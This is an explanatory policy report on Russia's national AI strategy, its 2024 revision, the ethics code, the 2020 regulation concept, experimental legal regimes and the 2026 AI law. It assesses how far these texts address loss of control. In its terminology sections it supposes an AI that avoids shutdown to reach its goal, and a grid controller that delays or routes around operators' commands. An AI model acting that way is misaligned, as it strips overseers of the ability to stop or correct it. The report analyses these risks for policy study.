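# Russia's national AI strategy, its 2024 revision and the AI ethics code

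## The documents, their authors and their legal force

Russia's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rests on a national strategy and a voluntary ethics code. President Vladimir Putin approved the strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024, and large Russian companies signed the code in October 2021. A federal law on AI followed in July 2026. Most of the strategy concerns growth: research money, data, processors, trained staff and independence from foreign suppliers. How much of these texts deals with the dangers of AI, above all the danger that people lose control of a very capable system, and is anyone required to act on those passages?

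Putin told students in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017 that "Whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world". Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, treats the remark as hyperbole.

The main documents, by date:

- 10 October 2019: the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 ("the strategy"), which Putin approved by Decree No. 490.
- 19 August 2020: a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024, which the government approved by Order No. 2129-r.
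- 26 October 2021: the AI ethics code ("the code"), which covers civilian AI only.
- 15 February 2024: Decree No. 124, with which Putin amended the strategy ("the 2024 revision"). The changes run to around 40 pages, according to the state news agency TASS.
- July 2026: the federal law on support for the development of AI technologies.

### What binds whom

Under article 90 of the Russian Constitution, a presidential decree is binding throughout the country as long as it does not contradict the Constitution or a federal law. Almost all the orders in Decree No. 490, however, are addressed to the state itself, according to the English text in *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Putin told the government to write AI into the national digital economy programme and approve a federal AI project by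 15 December 2019, to report to him every year, and to set aside money in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. Paragraph 3 makes the strategy the basis for federal and regional programmes and for the planning of state corporations and companies with state participation.

None of this imposes a duty on private developers outside those programmes. The strategy's principles, which include security and the protection of human rights, are obligatory "during the implementation of this Strategy", and the text sets no penalty for breaching them. The strategy is more likely to affect private firms financially. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) point out in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* that the state recognises a technology by naming it in the strategy, and that its developers can then qualify for public support and tax relief.

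A government concept has less legal force. It guides ministries on which rules to draft, and companies have nothing to obey until a ministry or parliament adopts those rules. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, estimate that officials had carried out more than half of the 2020 concept by late 2024, when its term was ending.

The code binds only those who join it, and only morally. AI Alliance Russia, the business association that drew it up, presented it from the start as a "recommendation document". Buryaga and colleagues class it as "soft law" but note that officials could make adherence a condition of government support. Because the state provides much of Russia's research money, ignoring the code could then mean losing funding. The Russian text, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, covers only ethical matters that Russian law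 and technical regulations do not yet govern, so each new statute on these matters should narrow the code's scope.

Of the documents covered here, only the 2026 law creates general legal duties, and it does so only within its subject. Кузнецов (2026), in *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*, quotes its first clause, which concerns the development, introduction and use of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that write text or make images. The State Duma, parliament's lower house, passed the law on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. The mandatory requirements apply to models with at least one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and open models are exempt, according to *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Dexter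 (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект в России будет работать по новым правилам*, reports that owners of sites and apps with more than 500,000 daily users have a separate duty to make it possible to label AI content.

Press accounts conflict on when the law takes effect. Dexter reports that most provisions apply from 1 September 2026. Мельникова (2026), writing before the signing in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий. Что нужно знать*, gave roughly the same timing but expected certain provisions to take effect only on 1 March 2027. Парламентская газета gives 1 March 2027 as the date for the main part of the law.

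### The state, Sber and the AI Alliance

The president approves the strategy, a power now written into the 2026 law. In February 2026 Putin also created a presidential commission on AI. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) names Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and the president's deputy chief of staff, Maxim Oreshkin, as its co-chairs. The defence minister and the director of the FSB, the domestic security service, are members. The commission coordinates AI work across federal agencies, the central bank and the regions. It is also charged with analysing "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinating measures to "neutralize" them. Given the commission's membership, these threats could easily be military or political.

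The strategy assigns coordination below the president to a government commission on digital development. According to CSET (2022), the Ministry of Economic Development became the government's main AI policymaking body in December 2019, with an AI subcommittee co-chaired by the minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and the head of Sberbank, German Gref.

Sberbank, or Sber, is the country's largest bank, and the state owned 52% of it when Nocetti wrote in 2020. Sber prepared the draft of the national strategy, and Gref had begun calling the bank an AI company rather than a retail bank. Sber also sells its own AI model, GigaChat. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes it as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. Gref also sits on the new presidential commission.

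Paragraph 54 of the strategy called for an association to coordinate the businesses and scientific organisations that would carry out the strategy. Under paragraph 56 the association also helps the government write the action plan, and under paragraph 59 it helps prepare the amendments that the president is supposed to make every three years.

The AI Alliance soon filled this role. On 8 November 2019, four weeks after Putin signed the decree, Gref announced an alliance of six: Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, the state's sovereign fund. In TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, Gref described a public-private partnership supervised by the Ministry of Economic Development and open to companies of any size. The six signed the next day at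 an event where Putin spoke. According to TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance*, their declared goal was to reach leading positions on world AI markets.

The Alliance was not a legal entity at first, EWDN reported, and its members did not plan to ask for money from the state budget. It did intend to help write new regulation. It has since become a formal association with a director and a supervisory board chaired by Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy at Sberbank. Putin later assigned the Alliance, his administration and the government to draft changes to the strategy, which is the work that paragraph 59 gives to the association.

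Membership has spread well beyond technology firms. A list from Skoltech (2024), a Moscow technical university, includes the property developer Samolet, the fertiliser maker Uralchem, the farming group Rusagro, the petrochemical company Sibur and the steelmaker Severstal alongside Sber, Yandex, VK, Gazprom Neft and the investment fund. T-Technologies, the parent of T-Bank, was also a member by July 2026, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026). Most of these members build AI or want to use it at scale. The Alliance is also the code's secretariat.

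In July 2026, in AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026), Vedyakhin credited the Alliance with an important role in drafting the AI bill by presenting a consolidated business position. He added that heads of member companies sit on the presidential commission and lead key working groups there. The Alliance has an incentive to overstate its influence, but Meduza's list of the commission confirms the claim about Gref, and the strategy itself gave the association a formal role. The companies most affected by the AI rules have helped write them at each stage, which may help explain why the texts are lenient toward developers where they are.

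### The vocabulary of AI risk

One of the strategy's principles is "technological sovereignty", a state's ability to develop and run a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In paragraph 19, the drafters tie it to the "predominant use" of domestic AI. The principle stems from a fear of being cut off from those suppliers. Nocetti links it to the American sanctions that deprived the Chinese company Huawei of US-made components, which some in the Russian industry saw as a preview of their own future. The principle therefore addresses a risk posed by other states, not by how AI systems behave.

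"Strong AI" is the Russian documents' term for artificial general intelligence. In paragraph 9 of the strategy, the drafters describe it as a system that can solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. They contrast it with weak AI, which handles only highly specialised problems, and in 2019 they classed the products of machine learning as weak AI. The 2024 revision added a formal definition of strong AI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. The division between weak and strong AI does not suit newer models well. Гончарук (2026), in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, describes the large foundation models covered by the new law as able to solve tasks at a human level, from writing texts and music to analysing data. Such models are hardly specialised, and the law regulates them whether or not they count as strong AI.

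The remaining terms come from the international debate on AI safety. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions cause serious harm. It can happen without malice or consciousness in the machine. If a system is trained to reach a goal and is good at planning, a plan that includes avoiding shutdown may score better than one that does not, because being switched off would prevent the system from reaching the goal. A more capable system can find and carry out more such plans.

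Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of lasting damage to a whole society. It overlaps with loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe by designing a pathogen with an AI model that stays under its operators' control, while a trading program that its owners cannot stop might ruin only one bank. The worry about strong AI is that the two would occur together, since a system with broad abilities could do damage in many places at once and would be harder to stop.

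Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system makes further improvements, would make that worse. If each round goes faster than the last, the people in charge have less and less time to test what they are running. The AI Alliance Russia website uses similar language to advertise GigaAgent, a "self-developing agent" whose evolution visitors to a 2026 exhibition in Shanghai could watch live. But an agent can gather notes and tools as it works without redesigning its underlying model, so the advertisement is not evidence of recursive self-improvement in that stronger sense.

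Human oversight is the usual remedy in policy documents, but the term covers arrangements of very different strength. A person may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, watch a running system with the power to interrupt it, or only review the results later. A rule that some human must answer for whatever the system does is weaker still, because it gives that person a motive to be careful but does not ensure that they can stop the system.

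### Three things that "safety" can mean

Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. Translators have to choose between them, and the choice can hide what a passage is about. For example, a passage on the *bezopasnost* of an AI system that balances the load on a regional power grid could be about preventing accidental blackouts, deliberate ones, or both.

In the first case, an intruder breaks in and feeds the system false readings. This is a security failure, and the defences are those of ordinary information security, such as access controls and protected data channels. In the second, nobody interferes, but the weather is unlike anything in the training data and the system misjudges demand. This is a failure of reliability, which engineers address with testing, certification and backup equipment. In the third, the system is intact and capable, but it has learned that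 its performance score drops when operators step in. It therefore delays their commands or routes around them, and the city loses power while they try to regain control. This is a failure of control over a system that acts on its own. Better passwords would not have prevented it, and ordinary product tests might well have missed it, because the system performs well until somebody tries to overrule it.

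Reliability and control can conflict. Paragraph 34 of the strategy calls for common standards of "security (including fault tolerance)". Fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when parts fail, is desirable in a grid controller on an ordinary day, but the ability to keep running through interruptions is a hazard in a system that no longer follows commands. "Trusted AI", the official Russian term for AI that meets set requirements of security and reliability, covers those two properties by definition but covers control only if somebody writes it into the requirements.

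Some passages don't fit neatly into any of the three. The strategy's principle of security, in paragraph 19, forbids using AI to harm people or organisations on purpose, which is a rule against human misuse. It also requires the prevention and minimisation of "negative consequences", a phrase broad enough to include loss of control but too vague to require anything specific about it. Парламентская газета lists the security of "the individual, society and the state" among the aims of the 2026 law, which can cover foreign interference and harmful content as easily as an AI system that will not stop.

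## The national AI strategy of 2019

The strategy has 59 numbered paragraphs, most of which set out how Russia is to build, sell and use more AI. It begins with definitions and a short history of the field, then sets out principles and goals. The chapters that follow cover research, software, data, hardware, staff and regulation, and each ends with targets for 2024, 2030 or both. Putin amended the text heavily in 2024, after the original had guided Russian AI policy for more than four years.

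### The danger of falling behind

Paragraph 23 sets the goals of raising the population's well-being and quality of life, ensuring national security and public order, and making the Russian economy competitive, with "leading positions the world over" in AI. CSET's translation has "rule of law" instead of "public order," but the original Russian word, *pravoporyadok*, is closer in meaning to the order police keep than to the law courts apply.

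Paragraph 24 sets six tasks for the state: supporting research, developing software, improving the supply and quality of data, making hardware easier to get, training specialists and informing the public, and creating a system of regulation. The first five promote AI, while regulation could either promote or restrict it.

The strategy explains its urgency in paragraphs 16 to 18. It says a few leading players are working to dominate the world market and are putting up barriers against everyone else. It calls its own implementation "a necessary condition" for Russia to join the leaders and so gain technological independence. If Russia does not develop competitive AI, the strategy says, its priority research and technology programmes will slow down and it will fall behind others economically and technologically.

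The Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice from that December, puts the same fear in market terms, warning that competing countries would divide the world market among themselves and that Russia's strategically vital industries would suffer. The drafters expected the market to grow from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion by 2024. Putin, presenting the strategy, spoke of nearly 17-fold growth to about $500 billion, as Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence* reports. Forecasts this far apart were a poor basis for planning, but both supported the conclusion that Russia had to move fast.

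### Seven principles

Paragraph 19 contains the principles that everyone carrying out the strategy must observe:

- human rights and freedoms, including the right to work and the chance to learn new skills;
- security, which means no deliberate harm with AI and "the prevention and minimization of the risks of negative consequences";
- transparency, or "the intelligibility of artificial intelligence work", together with equal access for users to information about the algorithms in a product;
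- technological sovereignty, or "the necessary level of Russian Federation self-sufficiency" in AI;
- close ties between research and industry;
- "reasonable thrift", which means adapting existing state measures first;
- competition, though only between Russian organisations.

The strategy does not rank these principles, and they can conflict. For example, a ministry might have to choose between a foreign system for reading medical scans and a domestic one that misses more tumours. The security principle favours the foreign system, while the sovereignty principle favours the domestic one. The ministry would probably buy the domestic one, because the sovereignty principle includes an instruction to use mostly domestic technology and the security principle includes no instruction. The strategy sets no test or threshold for when a risk is small enough, and it gives no authority the job of deciding.

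The strategy's transparency principle uses the Russian word *obyasnimost*, "explainability", and covers the process by which a system reaches its results. Yet paragraph 8 describes neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, as "extremely difficult to interpret". An official who took the principle literally could hardly approve a neural network for any state programme. Since the strategy depends on neural networks, the principle can only have been an aspiration.

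### Opaque networks as a problem of trust

Paragraph 8 of the strategy comes closest to describing how an AI system can go wrong. It says that machine learning needs representative and correctly labelled data, or its results will be biased. It also says that people cannot easily see how a neural network reaches an answer. The strategy's concern about this is that the public distrusts what it does not understand, and that this distrust "may be an obstacle" to the development of AI.

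In CSET's English translation, the user may doubt a network's results and reject them, while in the Russian original a person may cancel them (*otmeneny chelovekom*). The passage therefore presents a human's power to overrule the machine as one of the drawbacks of opacity. For anyone worried about loss of control, that power is the safeguard, and the danger is that people will lose it or stop using it.

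Opacity can do harm even where trust is high. A hospital's network might detect pneumonia well in tests because it has learned to recognise the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients. If the hospital replaced its scanners, the network would start to miss cases, and the doctors who trust it most would be the last to notice. Fixing this would require someone to find out what the network has learned, and a campaign to raise trust would make the problem worse.

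Paragraph 45 of the strategy provides for a state campaign to inform the public of "the benefits and the safety" of AI, wording that assumes AI is safe. According to its official passport, the document that fixes its targets and budget, the federal project that followed set aside 305 million roubles for raising trust and aimed to reach at least 32 million people by 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from CNA, an American defence research centre, describes plans for an annual index of trust. The index would record the share of people willing to use AI in everyday life, which could rise because of either safer AI or better advertising.

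Paragraph 5 contains one exception to this pattern, which is easy to miss in English. It lists promising research methods, including what CSET translates as "interpretive data processing". The Russian adjective, *interpretiruemaya*, means "interpretable", so the phrase refers to processing whose steps a person can follow. Research on this would address the opacity itself, but it is one item in a long list, and the drafters set no target for it.

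### Strong AI as something to build

In paragraph 9, the strategy calls the creation of strong AI a complex scientific problem and gives its only warning about strong AI, that solving this problem may lead to "negative consequences". It attributes the consequences to the "social and technological changes" that accompany the development of AI. That fits lost jobs or a disrupted industry well enough. It could be stretched to cover a system that its operators cannot stop, but nothing in the paragraph suggests that reading, and the strategy describes no particular harm.

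Paragraph 30 then directs basic research towards creating strong AI. It sets three priorities:

- imitating biological systems of decision-making, such as a bee swarm or an anthill;
- autonomous self-learning and algorithms that adapt to new tasks;
- autonomous breaking down of difficult tasks and the search for solutions.

Under paragraph 31, continuous state support for this research is meant to secure Russia's leadership in "prospective artificial intelligence techniques", a term defined to include work on strong AI.

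The last two priorities describe a system that sets its own intermediate steps and improves with experience. These abilities are useful, but they would also let a system work around an operator who wants to switch it off. The strategy neither pairs them with research on keeping such systems correctable nor requires tests before each increase in capability.

The strategy both warned of strong AI and ordered its creation, probably because strong AI seemed very far away. In an August 2020 interview summarised by CNA, Alexander Vedyakhin, who coordinated Sberbank's AI laboratory, doubted that a fully sentient AI like the one in *The Terminator* was possible, and thought it a very long way off if it was. The same summary includes a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outdo humans in most fields within 45 years. On that timetable, a Russian ministry in 2019 could reasonably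 leave the control problem to its successors. But the timetable was a guess, and paragraph 30 required the research to start at once regardless.

"Strong AI" may instead have been partly a label for attracting money. CNA's analysts thought the term overly ambitious when it reappeared in the federal project, and suspected that officials meant something short of human-level intelligence. If they were right, paragraph 30 was less reckless than it looks, but its drafters had not thought hard about what they were asking for.

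### Which decisions a machine may take

In paragraph 48, which opens the chapter on regulation, the strategy says that Russia must adapt its laws and work out ethical norms to stimulate the development and use of AI. It then warns that "excessive regulation" could significantly slow development. Paragraphs 8, 18 and 48 all express concern about delay. Distrust and too many rules could hold back AI, and a lack of competitive AI would slow the country's priority research and technology programmes.

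Most of paragraph 49 follows from this. Officials are to ease access to data (including medical records, mostly in anonymous form), remove barriers to exports, attract investment, and set common standards and certification. They are also to draw up ethical rules, which the 2021 code later provided. Point (c) contains the strategy's only rule on human control.

Under point (c), the government is to create legal conditions for AI systems to take certain decisions themselves, except those that "might infringe upon the rights and legitimate interests of individuals". A public authority that delegates part of its work to AI systems must keep for itself the functions "aimed at ensuring the safety of the public and the nation".

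Rosselkhoznadzor, the federal agency for veterinary and plant-health supervision, had some plans that fell within this limit and others that did not. According to the passport, the agency was to introduce software that reads incoming letters, identifies their subject and prepares a reply. If the software decides on its own which department gets a farmer's letter, the worst likely result is a delay. The farmer's rights are unaffected and sorting post is not a security function, so the agency may delegate the decision.

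The agency also planned to scan satellite images for breaches of land law, such as fields that their owners leave unused or cover with rubbish. The software may flag a field, but under point (c) an official has to decide whether to fine the owner or order them to give up the land. This is because either penalty affects the owner's property and the software could be wrong, for example if the field is lying fallow for a good reason.

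The security exception covers some decisions that the first exception does not. For example, the Emergencies Ministry planned to use AI to forecast rising rivers. The forecast is only advice, but a person must decide when to sound the alarm in a town, because that decision affects public safety even though an alarm infringes nobody's rights.

This is a sensible rule for offices, and it is strict in one respect, because it covers any decision that *might* infringe rights. But point (c) is an instruction to future lawmakers and banned nothing by itself in 2019. It also does not distinguish between an official who checks the software's advice and one who approves it without checking. CNA reports that by August 2020 Sberbank was using AI assistance in all of its credit decisions and had cut the time for a decision to seven minutes, which leaves little time to reconsider the software's advice.

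For loss of control, the larger gap is that point (c) sorts decisions by subject rather than systems by capability. A very capable system could make only permitted decisions, such as scheduling, purchasing and routing, and still do serious damage by combining them. To prevent that, someone would have to monitor the system while it runs and be able to interrupt it, but the strategy requires neither.

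Vedyakhin said that humans should keep critical decisions for now, including driving a car and the final say in medical treatment, but that AI could take them over after enough training, under rules that humans provide. Point (c) does not allow for this later handover, so it is stricter on paper. Practice was looser than either position, as the government approved the federal project on 27 August 2020, the day the interview came out, with a target of 5,000 driverless vehicles on public roads by 2024. The vehicles were also meant to serve as mobile checkpoints for traffic offences.

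### What the government had to measure

The strategy's general wishes were to become numbers in an action plan. Paragraph 56 instructs the government to draw up this plan with the business association, and to set performance indicators based on thirteen paragraphs:

| Paragraphs | Deadline | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| 27, 28 | None | AI developers in leading world positions; registered inventions in industrial use; organisations and public bodies that use AI |
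| 33 | 2024 | Scientific articles and citations; registered research results; products based on them |
| 35, 36 | 2024 and 2030 | Open-source libraries by Russian specialists in wide use worldwide; Russian software developers among the market leaders |
| 40, 41 | 2024 and 2030 | Datasets on public platforms, with reliable protection of personal data; enough data for all urgent tasks |
| 43, 44 | 2024 and 2030 | Data centres and processors that match foreign ones; wide sales of those processors in Russia and abroad |
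| 46, 47 | 2024 and 2030 | People with AI skills; world-class courses and an end to the shortage of specialists |
| 50, 51 | 2024 and 2030 | Legal conditions for the strategy; a flexible system of regulation |

Nearly all the targets here are quantities of output: papers, products, processors and graduates. Paragraph 40 adds a duty to protect personal data. Public safety comes up only in paragraph 51, which requires that the regulatory system of 2030 "guarantees public safety" and stimulates the development of AI. To measure public safety, officials would have to count something, such as accidents involving AI or products that fail a safety test, but the strategy does not require anyone to record these.

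Paragraph 56 also requires a description of the risks "associated with the implementation of this Strategy" and ways of minimising them. In a government action plan, this most naturally means risks that could stop the plan from working, such as budget cuts, delayed processors or the emigration of specialists. A drafter could have added harms from AI systems to the list, but that would have gone beyond the instruction.

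Paragraph 57 is some evidence to the contrary. It requires research that predicts how AI technologies will develop and forecasts the "social and ethical aspects of their use". Officials must take the results into account when they make decisions. If done seriously, this research could have led to the problem of control. Forecasters who expected systems to plan over weeks without supervision would soon have had to ask how people could stop them, and officials would have had to consider the answer.

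But the drafters gave this research no institution, deadline or duty to publish, and they left paragraph 57 off the list of paragraphs that need indicators. They described the purpose of the research as analytical support for carrying out the strategy. The federal project included a yearly public forum on the ethics of using AI, which shared a budget line of 897 million roubles with monitoring, a web portal, opinion polls and an index of how ready companies were to adopt AI. A forum can raise awkward questions, but officials can ignore it, whereas under paragraph 57 they cannot ignore research in the same way.

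Paragraph 25 calls for an "integrated security system" covering the creation, development, introduction and use of AI. This appears to be the broadest protective provision in the text, but it has no indicator either. The closest match in the federal project is 100 million roubles for the Academy of Cryptography to study information security in AI systems for state use, which covers intrusions but not unintended behaviour by the AI system itself.

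### The late federal project

Foreign analysts doubted from the start that the strategy would be carried out as written. In an October 2019 assessment, CSET found no concrete deadlines, no budget and no means of enforcement. Its analysts could not tell who led the government commission in charge, which agencies sat on it or to whom it reported. They called the measures of progress vague and could not establish whether funding had been secured. Because there was little private investment in Russian AI, they expected the state and state-owned companies to do most of the work, in a stagnant economy under sanctions.

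Some of this criticism was too harsh. Putin's decree did set a few firm dates, including 15 December 2019 for the federal project, and the strategy has two rounds of targets. But many of those targets call only for a "significant increase" in something, which is so vague that officials can hardly miss it. CSET predicted that a plan without accountability would run late, and this proved correct within weeks.

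On 4 December 2019 the Ministry of Economic Development still expected the federal project to be approved that month, but it was not. By the following spring officials were discussing merging it with another federal project, Digital Technologies, and people in the industry objected. CNA (2020) attributes their resistance to a fear that AI money would end up in other areas of information technology. In July Putin told the government to approve the project by autumn.

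Early in 2020, the planned budget up to 2024 was 125 billion roubles, including 89.7 billion from the federal budget. By August, the total had fallen to 27.7 billion, including 22.4 billion in federal money. CNA, citing the Russian business daily *Kommersant*, attributes the cut to the pandemic. In *Kommersant*'s *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* (2020), a source familiar with the budgeting instead calls the smaller sum only the "central part" of the money and expects ministries to pay for the rest from their own digitisation budgets, so that the total might even exceed the first plan. The source gave no figures. A technology consultant at KPMG in Russia thought subsidies could do harm in any case, since they encourage "technologies of receiving government subsidies".

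The government commission approved the project on 27 August 2020, more than eight months late, with work to begin on 1 January 2021. The health ministry, the agriculture ministry and Rosselkhoznadzor were among the agencies that had refused to approve it, according to ICT.Moscow's *"Artificial Intelligence" federal project was approved* (2020). They may have refused because the project's passport set AI targets for all three to meet out of their own digitisation programmes.

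The approved budget was 36.3 billion roubles over four years, including 29.4 billion in federal money. That was more than the August figure but less than a third of the original plan. The budget probably shrank again, since around late 2024 *National strategy*, on Russia's national AI portal, listed 24.1 billion roubles of budget money and 5.1 billion from other sources. The *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), from a centre at MIPT, a leading Moscow technical institute, found that Russian AI lagged behind other countries at the end of 2020 and recommended raising research funding three- to fivefold.

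The action plan was also delayed. The ministry had scheduled its approval for 2020, but the passport moved it to 2021. The strategy had no target values or description of risks for well over a year, because both belonged in that plan.

Neither the early critics nor the officials were much concerned with safety. CSET, KPMG's consultant and the Moscow institute all asked whether Russia would build AI fast enough and spend its money well. CSET's one point related to danger was that the strategy hardly touches on defence, although the Russian military was working on robotic and unmanned systems. The document sets out no limits on the army's use of AI. Eurasia Daily Monitor saw a hint of the military work in the strategy's definitions, which list robotics and "unmanned vehicle control" as related areas; Russia had tested both in Syria.

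### Spending and results up to 2024

Four items made up 84% of the project's budget. The largest, at 10.3 billion roubles, paid for trials of AI in priority industries through the Skolkovo innovation fund. Research centres were to get 7.3 billion, small firms and other developers 7.1 billion in grants, and makers of specialised hardware 6 billion. Early in the project, the economy ministry prepared rules for distributing 16.5 billion roubles in subsidies between 2021 and 2023. CSET's *Draft resolutions have been prepared concerning the allocation of 16.5 billion rubles* describes the recipients as organisations that run pilot projects, fund small companies and hold programming contests.

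The passport has six headline indicators: papers at top conferences, ministries with plans for adopting AI, specialists trained, the size of the AI community, companies supported, and how satisfied people in the field are with working in Russia. None concerns the safety of AI systems. The amounts that clearly went to security or reliability, 100 million roubles for the cryptographers and 242 million for technical standards, come to less than 1% of the total. An unknown share of the money for research centres should be added, because the passport lists trusted software and AI ethics among their fields, although it lists strong AI first.

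The best-documented results for 2024 are scientific publications, which exceeded the project's targets. *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*, a statement from the science ministry (Minobrnauki), reports 165 articles in top-quartile journals and 111 papers at leading conferences, each against a plan of 90. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78, meaning that 78 papers had at least 78 citations each, against a plan of 56. The ministry was reporting on its own work, but the targets were the same as in the 2020 version of the passport.

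The research centres were also set up. The project required at least six a year, and HSE University, which hosts one, describes a first wave of six whose three-year cycle ended in 2024. The legal conditions that paragraph 50 required by 2024 were only partly in place, judging by Neznamov and colleagues' estimate for the 2020 regulation concept.

Processors were the hardest target. Paragraph 43 required Russian microprocessors by 2024 that were "not inferior to their global equivalents" in speed and energy efficiency. Less than a year later, the government had already lowered its ambitions and planned to spend the 6 billion roubles for hardware on three niche systems, chosen after a market study. Even if all three had succeeded, Russia would not have had a general-purpose processor to match the best foreign ones. Western governments tightened their controls on chip exports after the full-scale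 invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which made the target even harder to reach. The science ministry's statement on the project's final year covers only publications.

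## The 2020 regulation concept and the experimental legal regimes

The strategy called for simpler ways to test AI products and bring them into use, but left the details to later rules. Those came in 2020, when Putin signed two laws that let companies try out AI under exemptions from existing rules, and the government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics in the rest of the legal system. ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020) reports that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin promised the concept would help remove barriers "from medicine to space" and said AI must be safe for people.

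### Encouragement first

*Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники до 2024 года* (2020) gives regulation the priority aim of stimulating the development and use of AI and robots in a "trusted and safe" form. Its first principle is "stimulation as the basis of regulation". It allows restrictions where AI carries an objectively high risk of harm to people, their rights, or the interests of society and the state, but not merely because a product uses AI.

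Officials deciding on a rule are to weigh the size and probability of the possible harm against the expected benefit. Another principle requires that risks to life, health, defence and state security be assessed and then minimised. The concept does not specify who should carry out the assessment or by what method.

The principle that humans must control AI applies only as far as "the required degree of autonomy" and other circumstances allow. The designer therefore sets the degree of autonomy first, and people keep whatever control is left. If a company decides that its delivery drone must fly for an hour without radio contact, nobody can call the drone back during that hour, and the company has still complied with the principle. For "smart city" systems such as traffic control, the concept also proposes rethinking the rule that a person must take part in each action, so that people set goals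 and supervise instead.

The concept does not mention strong AI. The nearest passage is a general rule that the state should limit systems able to harm people deliberately and on their own initiative. That would cover a robot that sets out to injure someone, but probably not a system that avoids shutdown only to reach its goal, since it does not aim to hurt anyone.

The concept raises two useful safeguards for consumer products that could cause harm: a "red button" that lets the user stop the system in an emergency, and a "black box" that records what happened. But it only asks officials to clarify whether and when such features are needed, and the same passage rules out any additional restrictions on these products up to 2024. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the AI Alliance has since drafted a successor to run until 2030.

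### How an experimental regime works

An experimental legal regime is a temporary exemption that lets named participants test a technology. Federal Law No. 123-FZ, which took effect on 1 July 2020, gave Moscow the first one for AI. Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* describes it as a "digital sandbox", a territory where firms can test technologies that fall outside current legislation. Participants get access to anonymised data. If a product proves beneficial, the city can make its use mandatory and other regions can copy it.

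Putin signed the general law on 31 July. Neznamov and colleagues, lawyers at Sberbank, list it among the provisions of the concept that officials have carried out, but parliament had passed it nearly four weeks before the government approved the concept. Their estimate that more than half of the concept was fulfilled is therefore somewhat generous.

Federal Law No. 258-FZ, in its 2021 wording, sets out the procedure:

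1. A Russian company, sole trader or public body applies to the economy ministry, or to the central bank if the product is financial. The applicant has to show that existing rules make its innovation impossible or much harder, and must submit a risk assessment, safeguards and a draft programme.
2. The economy ministry asks for opinions from the ministry responsible for the sector, an organisation representing business and, for a regime in a single region, the regional government. One negative opinion does not end the matter, because a coordinating body tries to settle disagreements.
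3. The government approves the programme. This lists the rules that participants may disregard, the rules that replace them, the territory, the compulsory safeguards and the supervising authority. It can run for up to three years. It can override a federal law only where that law expressly allows it, and parliament added such permissions in July 2021.
4. During the experiment, participants register the people who deal with them, tell them about the special rules and answer complaints. The two ministries and the business organisation monitor the results.
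5. Before the programme expires, participants report on how it went. The economy ministry holds a public discussion, and the monitors decide whether the special rules should become general law. The government then amends the law or extends the regime by a year.

The government can also close a regime early if unforeseen risks arise that the participant cannot remove, including risks to transport or the power grid. The law excludes from the regimes any activities that pose a high risk to the vital interests of people, society or the state, such as the security of critical information infrastructure. The ministry can expel a participant for more than two breaches of the programme in a year, or for more than one gross breach. A single gross breach is enough only if the programme provides for it.

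By 2025 there were 16 regimes, most in transport and health. *Regulatory*, a page on the national AI portal, reports 11 regimes for AI and mentions 180 further proposals.

### The 2024 rules on harm

Under the original law, anyone who caused harm during an experiment had to pay for it under ordinary civil law, even if they had broken no rule. A programme could require participants to take out insurance, but did not have to. Putin asked the government several times from 2021 to decide who is responsible for harm caused by AI, and the State Duma passed amendments on 19 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*.

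The amendments took effect on 5 January 2025. According to the law firm Zuykov, they provide for records of AI technologies and access to information about who is responsible for harm, and they widen the range of people who can be held liable. Insurance against harm to other people's life, health or property became compulsory the same day, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025).

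A special commission now examines each case of harm from AI in an experimental legal regime. According to Battakhov and Ovchinnikova's *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence* (2024), the commission assesses how serious the harm is, what may have caused it, and whether anyone needs to take preventive measures. Under draft rules described in www1.ru's *Ministry of Economy Implements New Norms for Experimental Legal Regimes* (2024), the economy ministry could suspend a participant based on the commission's conclusion.

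The same amendments made the regimes easier to enter. Company heads with a criminal record may now apply, and the minimum time for considering and setting up a regime fell from 90 working days to 50, according to Moscow Polytechnic University's *Дайджест новостей нормативного правового регулирования рынка Автонет* (2024). The government can now extend a regime by up to three years and change its conditions at the same time. It must also report to parliament every year on all the regimes, according to a legal notice on the Odessky district's official website.

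### A driverless car, from exemption to accident

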